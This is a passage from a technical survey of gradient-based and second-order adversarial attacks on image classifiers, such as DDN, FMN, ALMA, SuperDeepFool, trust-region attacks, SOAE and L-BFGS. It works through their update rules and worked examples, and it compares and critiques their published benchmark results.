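The gradient at the input is (−1, −0.8) and the margin is 0.92, so DeepFool takes a step of length 0.92/1.281 = 0.718. The step overshoots the boundary because the boundary bends towards the input. The gradient at the new point is (−1, −2.595), about 30° from the line of the perturbation. Projecting the perturbation onto this gradient removes the sideways part and multiplies the length by the cosine of that angle, about 0.86. The classifier still misclassifies the resulting point, so the loop ends, and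 the line search shortens the perturbation to 0.476.

That matches the true minimum to three decimal places after only two gradients. The same line search applied to DeepFool's perturbation gives 0.540, which is 14% too long. The projection finds the perpendicular only approximately, but a small sideways error near the closest boundary point hardly changes the distance.

### DDN: the gradient sets only the direction

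Other attacks start from a weakness of Carlini and Wagner's method, which reruns a whole optimisation for each value of its penalty weight c. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best weight on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, DDN, has no penalty weight. It keeps a perturbation δ and a radius ε, and updates both at every iteration:

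δ ← δ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

ε ← 1.05 ε if the current point is still classified correctly, 0.95 ε if not

δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

L is the cross-entropy loss, and the step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. The gradient changes only the direction of the perturbation, whose length depends on whether the network classifies the image correctly. The attack then clips the pixels to their allowed range. Each iteration takes two queries.

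DDN also tends to cross the boundary perpendicularly. When the gradient points along δ, adding it and rescaling leaves the direction unchanged. The perturbed point then alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, which allows a finer search than single 5% steps.

Rony and colleagues compared 100 iterations of DDN with the full Carlini-Wagner attack, attacking 1,000 images from each dataset:

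| Dataset | DDN: mean ℓ₂ size | DDN: time | Carlini-Wagner: mean ℓ₂ size | Carlini-Wagner: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.456 | 1.5 s | 1.396 | 857 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 4.7 s | 0.154 | 1,793 s |
| ImageNet | 0.383 | 594 s | 0.469 | 127,756 s |

DDN came within 5% on MNIST and did better on the other two datasets, although it missed 0.4% of the ImageNet images at this budget. It also rounded every image to 256 brightness levels, an extra restriction on the smallest perturbations.

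DeepFool did better in this comparison than its slanted boundary crossings might suggest. Its median perturbation length on ImageNet was 0.266, below the 0.319 that DDN reached even with 1,000 iterations, though DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. Its weakness was clearer on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where its successful perturbations had a mean length of 4.96, compared with 1.84 for DDN.

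### FMN: a radius for any norm

DDN works only with the ℓ₂ norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, follows the margin m instead of the cross-entropy, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax. It sets the radius by one of three rules:

- Before the first error, ε ← ‖δ‖ + m/‖∇m‖, which is DeepFool's estimate of where the boundary lies under the chosen norm.
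- After a failure, once the attack has found at least one error, ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
- After a success, ε ← (1 − γ)ε, or the smallest successful size so far if that is lower.

It then moves the perturbation against the margin's gradient and projects it onto the allowed ball:

δ ← Π_ε( δ − α · ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂ )

DDN always stretches or shrinks the perturbation to length ε, whereas FMN shortens it only if it is longer than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling stops an attack from exploring nearby points, especially when only a few pixels may change. Under ℓ₀, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. Both α and γ shrink during the run, so the point crosses the boundary in ever smaller steps as it moves along the boundary. Each iteration again takes two queries.

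FMN's largest gains came under ℓ₁. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, its median perturbation was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the best competing attack. Under ℓ₂, the medians were 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for Carlini-Wagner. These figures use the smallest perturbation found for each image across several runs with different settings or starting points, so they required more than the stated 1,000 queries. With one setting for all images, the ℓ₂ median was 0.67 for FMN and 0.66 for DDN.

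FMN also gets close to its final result quickly. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it needed only 7 to 28 queries to come within 10% of its ℓ₂ result after 1,000 queries. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes as queries.

### ALMA: a penalty weight that adjusts itself

ALMA keeps a penalty like Carlini and Wagner's but corrects its weight during a single run. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, built it from a standard method for constrained optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian. It minimises

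D(x + δ, x) + P(h, ρ, μ)

where D is the distance and h is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The division keeps h unchanged if someone multiplies all the logits by a constant. The penalty P increases with h, and its slope at h = 0 is μ, the multiplier. A second parameter, ρ, controls how sharply the penalty bends.

The textbook method minimises this objective almost to completion, replaces μ with the penalty's slope at the solution, and starts again. Rony and colleagues found this too slow, so ALMA updates μ at every iteration and smooths the changes:

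μ ← a μ + (1 − a) P′(h)

The smoothing factor a is 0.9 for runs of 1,000 iterations. Suppose μ and ρ are both 1. At h = 0.5, where the classification is still correct, ALMA's penalty has a slope of 2.125, so μ rises to about 1.11. At h = −0.5, past the boundary, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to about 0.94. Smoothing keeps μ from fluctuating too much, and on one MNIST image it reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

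At a solution, the gradients of the distance and the weighted penalty cancel, so they lie along the same line. This is the perpendicularity condition again, and μ is the weight that makes the two gradients equal in size. With squared ℓ₂ distance and an unscaled margin, the cat-and-dog example has μ = 2 × 0.28/5 = 0.112. Carlini and Wagner's attack has to find this value by repeated runs.

Each ALMA iteration uses two queries, and a short search for the initial step size adds a few more. Averaged over three CIFAR-10 networks, ALMA's median ℓ₂ perturbation size was 0.38 after 2,000 queries, compared with 0.40 for Carlini-Wagner after about 156,000. Repeating a targeted form of APGD at different perturbation budgets also gave 0.38, but took about 10,700 queries. On MNIST, ALMA did worse than DDN in short runs, with an average median of 2.38 after 100 iterations compared with DDN's 1.86. After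 1,000 iterations, both reached 1.61.

ALMA can also minimize distances other than norms, such as CIEDE2000, which measures how different two colours look to people. On CIFAR-10, ALMA's average median CIEDE2000 distance was 0.78. A Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to the same formula had an average median of 0.93 and used almost seven times as many queries.

### The attacks side by side

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran all these attacks and FAB under ℓ₂. FAB is another first-order attack that repeatedly linearises the boundary and steps towards the point on it nearest to the original input. Each cell gives the median perturbation size, with the number of gradient computations in brackets.

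| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
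| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool's perturbations were 41% to 71% smaller than DeepFool's, but it needed roughly one and a half times as many gradients. Its lead over the best of the other attacks is much less certain, because the medians are rounded to two decimals and the difference between 0.09 and 0.10 could be almost zero. Comparing gradient counts also favors SuperDeepFool, because it stops by itself while DDN, FMN and ALMA run for a fixed number of iterations even if they converge early. SuperDeepFool was still about three times as fast as FMN, the next fastest, on the CIFAR-10 network, taking 0.48 seconds compared with 1.42.

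The ranking changed on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. ALMA reached a median of 1.26 with 1,000 gradients and SuperDeepFool 1.37 with 52. Both succeeded on every image, while Carlini-Wagner succeeded on fewer than 5%. (*AttackBench*, from Cinà and colleagues, ranks many such attacks at equal cost, which is a fairer test of their relative strength.)

Finding smaller perturbations can change conclusions about a network's design. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling. Pooling more than doubled the median perturbation found by DeepFool, from 0.40 to 0.90, but raised the median found by SuperDeepFool only from 0.16 to 0.21. Pooling seems to help a little, but most of the apparent gain came from DeepFool doing worse on the pooled network.

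SuperDeepFool does not fully meet its perpendicularity condition. Its average cosine was 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on a larger network, or angles of 44 and 37 degrees. If the boundary near those end points were flat, a cosine of 0.72 would mean a perturbation 39% longer than necessary. Real boundaries are not flat, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that smaller perturbations may be possible.

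### What tuning adds

FMN's default settings do not suit every network. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) made FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, giving 12 combinations. For each combination, it used 32 trials of Bayesian optimisation to search for the settings that gave the smallest median perturbation. This method fits a statistical model to earlier trials and uses it to choose the next settings.

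They tested the result under ℓ∞ on 12 networks trained to resist attacks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. At the standard budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, the top-ranked configuration lowered measured accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with default FMN. For six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the best configuration kept ordinary gradient descent and FMN's original schedule, but replaced the margin with a scaled version like ALMA's and tuned the step settings.

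The top-ranked FMN configuration gave lower accuracy than the better of two APGD versions on seven networks, equal accuracy on one and higher accuracy on four. The differences ranged from 1.4 points in FMN's favour to 0.6 against it, on test sets of 1,000 images. Tuning therefore brought FMN roughly level with a strong fixed-budget attack, and FMN still produced a perturbation size for every image.

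Tuning is slow. One attack on 128 images took about 7.5 seconds, and 32 trials took 263 seconds. At that rate, running 32 trials for each of the 12 combinations would take almost an hour, and each new network needs its own search. Once tuned, FMN took about 5 seconds for a batch on one CIFAR-10 network and reached a median perturbation size of 0.053. APGD, repeated at different budgets, took 15 to 16 seconds to reach 0.054.

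### Local minima remain

None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove local convergence results for SuperDeepFool's DeepFool step and its projection separately, but not for the two combined.

With the input back at the origin in the parabola example, DeepFool's perturbation to (1, 0) is already perpendicular to the boundary there. The projection therefore changes nothing, and SuperDeepFool returns the same perturbation, which is 51% longer than necessary. DDN and FMN also stay on the axis from that start. In the ReLU example, all of these attacks can stop at the local minimum (3, 0).

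Results on trained networks also suggest that different attacks get stuck at different perturbations. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Rony and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that DDN, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool had found for each image. The mean size was 1.69, compared with 1.84 for DDN alone, so for some images another first-order attack had found a smaller perturbation than DDN. When Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks, they gave some of them only 100 to 200 queries because further optimisation rarely improved the result.

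A different starting point can help. FMN can start from an input that the network already assigns to another class, then run a 10-step binary search for the boundary between that input and the original. In the ReLU example, starting at (0, 2) leads to (0, 1.1), and from there FMN can move to the nearest error, at distance 1.094. But starting at (5, 0) leads back to (3, 0).

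## Attacks that use second derivatives

The attacks described so far detect a boundary's curvature only by moving and computing a new gradient. A second-order attack measures the curvature at the current point and accounts for it before taking the step. Each step should make more progress but requires more computation, and the published experiments do not show that the extra progress justifies the extra computation.

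### The trust-region attack

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, borrowed a standard method from numerical optimisation. Their attack picks one rival class at the start, using DeepFool's estimate of which boundary is nearest. It then works on the margin between the correct class and that rival. At each step it approximates the change in the margin by a quadratic model:

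q(s) = g · s + ½ s · Hs

Here s is the step, g is the margin's gradient at the current point and H is its Hessian. The attack looks for the step that makes q(s) lowest, subject to ‖s‖ ≤ r. The radius r marks how far it trusts the model. After taking the step, it computes a ratio:

ρ = (actual change in the margin) / q(s)

If ρ is above 0.9, the model predicted well and the attack enlarges the radius by a fixed factor. If ρ is below 0.5, the attack shrinks the radius by the same factor. Otherwise, the radius stays the same. The loop ends when the network's prediction changes.

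The parabola from the earlier example, with margin 1 − x₁ − 2x₂² and the input at the origin, shows how the Hessian can improve a step. A first-order step of length 0.5 reaches (0.5, 0), where the margin is 0.5. A second-order step of the same length minimizes the quadratic model, which is exact here, and reaches one of the points (0.25, ±0.433), where the margin is 0.375. With a length of 0.661, the second-order step would reach one of the two nearest boundary points.

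With a radius of 1, however, the quadratic step goes to (0.25, ±0.968), far beyond the boundary, and has length 1, the same as DeepFool's perturbation. Because the attack minimises the margin within the radius, not the distance to the boundary, too large a radius gives an oversized perturbation even when the model is good.

The ratio test is limited too, because it checks the model only along the path taken and cannot detect a closer boundary off to one side. In the ReLU example, where the nearest error lies across a kink, the model predicts the margin perfectly all the way to the local minimum at (3, 0), so the ratio is 1 at every step and the radius keeps growing.

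### Hessian-vector products and the Lanczos method

The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels it has about 23 billion, which would fill 90 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Fortunately, an attack can work with products of the Hessian and a chosen vector v, and it can compute these without ever storing the matrix. There are two common ways:

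Hv = ∇(g · v), with v held fixed

Hv ≈ (∇m(x + ηv) − ∇m(x)) / η

The first formula is exact, but it differentiates through the gradient calculation, which typically requires a few times as much computation as the gradient alone. The second needs only one extra gradient, but it is sensitive to η. If η is large, the formula measures how the gradient changes over some distance rather than at a point, while a very small η magnifies rounding errors.

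Yao and colleagues differentiate through the network and find the step with the Lanczos method. The method starts from g, multiplies repeatedly by H, and makes each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. After k products, it has a small set of directions spanning g, Hg, H²g and so on. The Hessian restricted to these directions is a small tridiagonal matrix, so the model is easy to minimise. The method tends to find the most strongly curved directions first, so a modest k can be enough.

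It can also miss a curved direction altogether. At the origin of the parabola example, g points along the x₁ axis and Hg is zero, so Lanczos started from g stays on that axis. It returns the same step as a first-order attack, even though the Hessian contains the curvature it missed. Starting slightly off the axis solves the problem, as it does for a first-order attack. Such exact symmetry would be rare in a trained network.

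### One Hessian step against one more gradient step

To test the second-order version, Yao and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. One was a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and the other was fully connected. They fixed the radius at 1 for both attacks and recorded the networks' accuracy after each step.

| Steps | AlexNet, first-order | AlexNet, second-order | Fully connected, first-order | Fully connected, second-order |
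|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 1 | 51.51% | 50.96% | 47.63% | 47.84% |
| 2 | 28.17% | 26.97% | 33.70% | 33.37% |
| 3 | 12.45% | 10.73% | 22.24% | 21.49% |
| 4 | 5.53% | 4.11% | 13.76% | 13.30% |
| 5 | 2.61% | 1.79% | 8.13% | 7.39% |
| 10 | 0.46% | 0.44% | 0.27% | 0.20% |

The Hessian helped at every step except the first on the fully connected network. Its largest gain was 1.7 percentage points, on AlexNet after three steps, and by the tenth step the two attacks performed almost equally well.

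The gain from using the Hessian looks even smaller when computation is taken into account. On both networks, at every point in the ten-step runs, taking one more first-order step lowered accuracy further than using the Hessian did. On AlexNet, for example, accuracy was 10.73% after three second-order steps and 5.53% after four first-order steps. A second-order step also takes more computation than one extra gradient step, because it needs Hessian-vector products as well as the gradient. Yao and colleagues describe it as significantly more computationally demanding and list this as a limitation of their method.

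Because the radius was fixed, the experiment measures progress per step, not the size of the final perturbations, and it did not use the ratio test. It does not rule out that a more accurate model matters more near the boundary, where an attack could use it to shorten a perturbation it has already found.

### The headline gains are first-order

Yao and colleagues' best-known results are for ReLU networks, where they omit the Hessian. The model is then just g · s, so the attack follows the gradient of the margin. It chooses the class as DeepFool does and uses either a fixed or an adaptive step length.

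This simple attack took 1.02 seconds per image on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, compared with 27.04 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table gives the ℓ₂ size of each perturbation as a fraction of the image's ℓ₂ norm.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.17% | 3.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Trust region, fixed radius | 0.13% | 1.5% |
| Trust region, adaptive radius | 0.14% | 2.3% |

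Carlini and Wagner's attack produced a larger average perturbation than DeepFool on all four ImageNet networks, which suggests that these results were not the best it could achieve. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, its average was slightly smaller than the trust-region attack's, at 0.62% against 0.66%. The evidence that the trust-region attack is faster is stronger than the evidence that it finds smaller perturbations.

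The adaptive radius, which makes this a trust-region method, did not reduce the perturbations much. Its average perturbations were close in size to those of the fixed radius, but its largest perturbation on VGG-16, another ImageNet network, was 3.8% of the image's length, compared with 1.2% for the fixed radius. Yao and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that they left at their default values. They had tuned the fixed radius by hand, so the main benefit of the adaptive radius was avoiding that work.

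They also claim perturbations up to 3.9 times smaller than DeepFool's. In the text, they give this figure for the largest perturbation of any image when attacking a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 towards the class with the most distant boundary. But their table lists 8.74% for DeepFool and 6.23% for the trust-region attack in that case, a factor of 1.4. The biggest ℓ₂ improvement in their tables is a factor of about 3.7, for the largest perturbation on VGG-16. When the attacks aimed at the nearest class, the average ℓ₂ perturbation was only 1.1 to 1.3 times smaller than DeepFool's.

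### What the Hessian of a ReLU network contains

Dropping the Hessian changes nothing on a ReLU network, because the margin is linear within each linear region, so its Hessian is zero there. The margin has kinks at the boundaries between regions, but these boundaries have zero volume, so an attack will almost never land exactly on one.

The cross-entropy loss still has a non-zero Hessian because of its softmax. With two classes, a margin m and a probability p for the correct class, this Hessian is

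∇²L = p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ

This matrix curves in only one direction, that of ∇m, which a first-order attack already has. For K classes the formula becomes

∇²L = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

where p is now the list of class probabilities and the rows of J are the gradients of the K logits. The matrix has at most K − 1 curved directions. For CIFAR-10 that means nine out of 3,072, and all nine are combinations of the class gradients that DeepFool computes anyway.

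The softmax Hessian can still help when the contributions of incorrect classes to the loss gradient cancel. Suppose the correct class has a constant logit of 2 and two incorrect classes have logits 3x₁ and −3x₁. At x₁ = 0 the gradient is exactly zero, so gradient ascent cannot move. The second derivative there is about 1.9, so moving in either direction raises the loss. An attack that targets one of the two incorrect classes would find the same direction with a single gradient.

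The Hessian doesn't help when the softmax saturates, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero and the Hessian vanishes along with the gradient. As in the ReLU example, it also contains no information about units that are switched off, although a finite difference can detect a unit switching if its step is long enough to cross the kink.

### Li and colleagues' attack on flat losses

Adversarial training can leave the loss very flat around each training image, which makes its gradient small. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, argued that attackers should turn to second derivatives in that situation. If the gradient is zero, the change in loss from a small perturbation r is approximately

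L(x + r) − L(x) ≈ ½ r · Hr

For a given length of r, this is largest when r points along the Hessian's leading eigenvector, the direction in which the loss curves upward most strongly. Computing that eigenvector exactly would be slow, so they simplify in three stages:

1. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector by starting from a random vector d and multiplying by H again and again. They do this only once and use Hd.
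2. A finite difference gives Hd ≈ (∇L(x + ξd) − ∇L(x)) / ξ, where ξ is a small step.
3. Since they assume that ∇L(x) is zero, Hd points in the direction of ∇L(x + ξd).

The second-order calculation thus reduces to one ordinary gradient, computed at a randomly shifted point. To reduce the randomness, the attack averages this gradient over Gaussian noise, divides the average by its length and uses the result as the direction for a PGD step.

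The derivation has two weak points. Li and colleagues justify the zero gradient by saying that adversarial training ends at a maximum of the loss with respect to the perturbation, but a maximum on the edge of the allowed ball can have a sizeable gradient pointing out of the ball. Also, one power-iteration step only roughly approximates the leading eigenvector unless that direction dominates.

The averaging causes a deeper problem. If the loss is quadratic near the input, the gradient at a shifted point is

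∇L(x + d) = ∇L(x) + Hd

Gaussian noise is as likely to be d as −d, so the Hd terms cancel and the average is just ∇L(x), without the curvature term that the derivation was meant to capture. Any gain from the attack must come from changes in the loss farther from x, such as other linear regions that the noise reaches, or from the randomness of averaging a limited number of samples.

Li and colleagues point out that the averaged gradient is the gradient of a smoothed loss. Following it is the same as expectation over transformation, an existing technique for attacking classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. The attack is first-order by the definition used here, since it computes only gradients.

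Its results on MNIST were nevertheless dramatic. A follow-up, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, compared it with PGD at an ℓ₂ budget of 4.0:

| Training method | Norm used in training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Li and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' | ℓ∞ | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | ℓ∞ | 91.7% | 3.2% |
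| Ensemble | ℓ∞ | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues' | ℓ₂ | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| TRADES | ℓ₂ | 91.7% | 81.7% |

TRADES penalises the network for giving different outputs on clean and perturbed images, and ensemble training uses adversarial examples made on other networks. The new attack had its large advantage only against networks trained under ℓ∞ on their own adversarial examples. A budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST, but at 2.0 the attack still reduced accuracy to 41%.

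Li and colleagues also tracked the size of the loss gradient during the attacks. On a TRADES network, the gradients during PGD were much smaller than on an ordinary network, while their own attack moved into areas with larger gradients. This fits their explanation that the loss is flat around each image. They saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that adversarial training does not flatten the loss in the same way there.

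The results show that ℓ₂ PGD badly overestimated the robustness of these MNIST networks, but they do not show that a stronger attack has to use curvature. DDN, which neither averages over noise nor estimates curvature, has a mean perturbation of 1.84 on Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network, less than half the budget at which PGD seemed to fail.

A simpler explanation is the length of PGD's steps. In the 2019 paper, the formula for PGD multiplies the raw gradient by a constant, while the new attack divides by the gradient's length. If Li and colleagues ran PGD as written, small gradients would have produced tiny steps, and normalising the gradients might have closed much of the gap. Comparing the new attack with normalised PGD, run from many random starts with the same total number of gradients, would have tested this directly.

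### TEAM: a full Hessian on a small network

*TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes the whole Hessian at the original image. For an untargeted attack, it builds a quadratic model of the correct class's logit or probability and minimises it within a perturbation bound. The bound starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 until the network makes an error. *TEAM* solves each problem through its Lagrangian dual, a related problem that is always convex. The Hessian may not be positive definite, so the dual's solution is accepted as an approximation.

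They attacked 300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using small networks that contain a layer of sigmoid units. That layer is smooth, so the logits have curvature that a pure ReLU network would lack. The mean ℓ₂ sizes were clearly smaller than those of the older attacks:

| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: TEAM / DeepFool | 0.91 / 2.21 | 0.29 / 0.90 |
| Random target class: TEAM / Carlini-Wagner | 1.84 / 2.21 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

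The experiment is weak evidence that the Hessian itself made the perturbations smaller. Qian and colleagues limited DeepFool to three rounds and fixed the penalty weight in Carlini and Wagner's attack at 1.0, which skips the search that makes that attack's perturbations small. Their ℓ∞ figures are also doubtful, because they report average changes of up to 3.2 for images whose pixels are supposed to lie between 0 and 1, where no change can exceed 1.

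To save time, TEAM also has a Gauss-Newton version, which replaces the Hessian of the chosen score f with ∇f ∇fᵀ. Qian and colleagues concede that this version does not find closer adversarial examples, and the algebra shows why. They add a multiple λ of the identity matrix so that they can invert the replacement, and the inverse then gives

(∇f ∇fᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ∇f = ∇f / (‖∇f‖² + λ)

The step points along the gradient. When λ is close to zero, its length is |f| / ‖∇f‖, which is DeepFool's formula applied to one class's score instead of the margin. The approximation avoids computing the Hessian but loses all of its directional information.

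### SOAE: Newton steps without the full matrix

*Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes SOAE, a later attack from some of the same researchers. The direction of each step is H⁻¹g, where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the loss. SOAE approximates this direction with GMRES, a method that picks the combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on whose product with H is closest to g. Each additional direction in the combination needs one Hessian-vector product, which SOAE gets from a finite difference of gradients.

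Newton's method would use the step −H⁻¹g, which leads to the point where the quadratic model is flat. On a ReLU network, the softmax loss curves upward within each linear region, so that point is a minimum of the model. The step in SOAE is meant to reach the model's maximum, but its plus sign only makes it go uphill.

SOAE is a fixed-budget attack, so its results are accuracies. These are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

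| Network trained with | PGD | AutoAttack | Li and colleagues' attack | SOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 40.32% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 43.49% | 40.26% |
| SOAR (a penalty on a second-order estimate of the loss) | 56.06% | 19.66% | 45.08% | 35.45% |
| SOAE | 54.72% | 45.98% | 47.73% | 49.27% |

SOAE beat AutoAttack on eight of the 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and did worse on the other four, by 3 to 19 points. On the SOAR networks, AutoAttack, which doesn't use second derivatives, found errors on many images where SOAE found none. SOAE had a larger lead on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 40.31%, compared with 48.66% for AutoAttack.

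The MNIST results are harder to trust. Qian and colleagues report that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified only 86% of clean digits correctly, and 56% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 89% correctly under PGD with a budget almost ten times as large, so something probably went wrong in Qian and colleagues' training.

Qian and colleagues stress that SOAE needs fewer than four iterations where PGD needs 7 or 20. But each SOAE iteration takes much more computation. At the accuracy settings they recommend, one iteration uses 65 to 117 directions on a CIFAR-10 image and 746 to 1,324 on an ImageNet image. Four iterations on CIFAR-10 would then take at least 260 gradients, compared with 20 for the longer PGD run. SOAE took an hour longer than AutoAttack to attack the whole CIFAR-10 dataset on the same graphics card.

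SOAE needs 65 or more directions, which is surprisingly many. A standard ResNet-18 uses ReLU units, so on CIFAR-10 the exact Hessian of its loss has at most nine curved directions, and nine Hessian-vector products should be enough to capture them. The higher number suggests that SOAE's finite differences are crossing kinks or picking up rounding errors. SOAE may be gathering useful information about neighbouring linear regions, but the quadratic model does not account for it.

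### SORA: curvature from gradients already computed

Estimating curvature takes almost no extra computation if the two gradients needed for a finite difference are available anyway. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) noticed in *SORA* that this happens during adversarial training with FGSM. Each training update computes a gradient g at a randomly shifted image to build the perturbation, then runs a backward pass on the perturbed image to update the weights. Extending that pass by one layer, to the input, gives a second gradient g′.

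Let p = sign(g) be FGSM's direction and α₀ the distance between the two points. Along p, the quadratic model of the loss rises by

α‖g‖₁ + ½ α² p · Hp

The second gradient supplies the missing curvature, since p · Hp ≈ (p · g′ − ‖g‖₁) / α₀. If the curvature is negative, the model peaks at

α* = α₀ / (1 − p · g′ / ‖g‖₁)

For example, if the slope along p falls by half over a distance of 0.02, the model's peak is at 0.04. If the slope does not fall, SORA takes the longest step allowed, twice the perturbation budget. To avoid a second pass over the same images, SORA applies the estimate to the next batch and smooths it over time. It also draws a random step length between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

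Unlike the other methods, SORA uses curvature only to choose how far to move, and it takes the direction from FGSM. It is meant to train a robust network with little computation, not to find the smallest perturbation of a given image. SORA addresses catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with FGSM suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues found that the angle between g and g′ gave early warning of this. In one CIFAR-10 run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the network's accuracies under FGSM and PGD did.

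On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, a network trained with SORA was 35.5% accurate under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, while one trained with plain FGSM was 0.4% accurate. The curvature estimate seems to have helped, because removing it cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest step for all but a few early batches, so the estimate hardly changed the attack.

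## Quasi-Newton and conjugate-gradient attacks

The earliest attack on deep networks already used curvature, in estimated form. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), who introduced adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for them with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, writes the problem as

minimise loss(x + δ, target class) + λ‖δ‖₂²

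subject to: x + δ lies in [0, 1]ᵈ

The loss is low when the network favours the target class. As with the constant c in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best weight λ is not known in advance, so the attack repeats the whole minimisation for a series of values.

The L-BFGS attack was slow, mostly because it required repeated minimisations. Its quasi-Newton curvature estimates add little computation beyond the gradient. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) judges the attack almost impossible to use for adversarial training on large datasets, where every image needs its own perturbation. FGSM, which needs only a single gradient, replaced it for that purpose. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both first-order, replaced it for finding small perturbations.

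### How BFGS estimates curvature

BFGS takes its name from Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. After each step it records two vectors: the step s, and the change y in the gradient between its two ends. For a quadratic function, y is exactly the Hessian times s, so each step reveals the curvature along one direction. BFGS keeps an estimate B of the inverse Hessian and corrects it so that By = s:

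B ← (I − ρ s yᵀ) B (I − ρ y sᵀ) + ρ s sᵀ, with ρ = 1/(s · y)

The next step then goes along −B∇f.

Take f = ½x₁² + 4.5x₂², whose gradient is (x₁, 9x₂) and whose minimum is at the origin. From (9, 1) the gradient is (9, 9), and the best step straight downhill leads to (7.2, −0.8), where the gradient is (7.2, −7.2). So s = (−1.8, −1.8), y = (−1.8, −16.2) and s · y = 32.4. Starting from the identity matrix, the update gives

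B = [ 1.72, −0.08 ; −0.08, 0.12 ]

The true inverse Hessian has 1 and 0.11 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The estimate is poor in the first coordinate because BFGS has measured only one direction so far. Even so, −B∇f is (−12.96, 1.44), which points exactly at the minimum, so a step of the right length reaches it. Gradient descent would zigzag, getting only 20% closer with each step, and would need 21 steps to reduce the distance to a hundredth of what it was.

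For a CIFAR-10 image, B has 9.4 million entries. The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, never forms the matrix. It stores the last m pairs of s and y, about 61,000 numbers when m = 10, and computes B∇f from them. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022) instead keeps the matrix small by changing only a few pixels.

*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) attributes these methods' mixed results in training networks to noisy gradients, billions of parameters, computationally heavy line searches and a non-convex loss. The first two hardly matter for an attack, which adjusts a single image and can compute its gradient without sampling noise. Non-convexity still matters because, as *Comparing BFGS and OGR for Second-Order Optimization* (2025) points out, BFGS keeps its curvature estimate positive definite and so can represent only upward curvature. The update works only if s · y is positive, where s is the step and y is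 the resulting change in the gradient.

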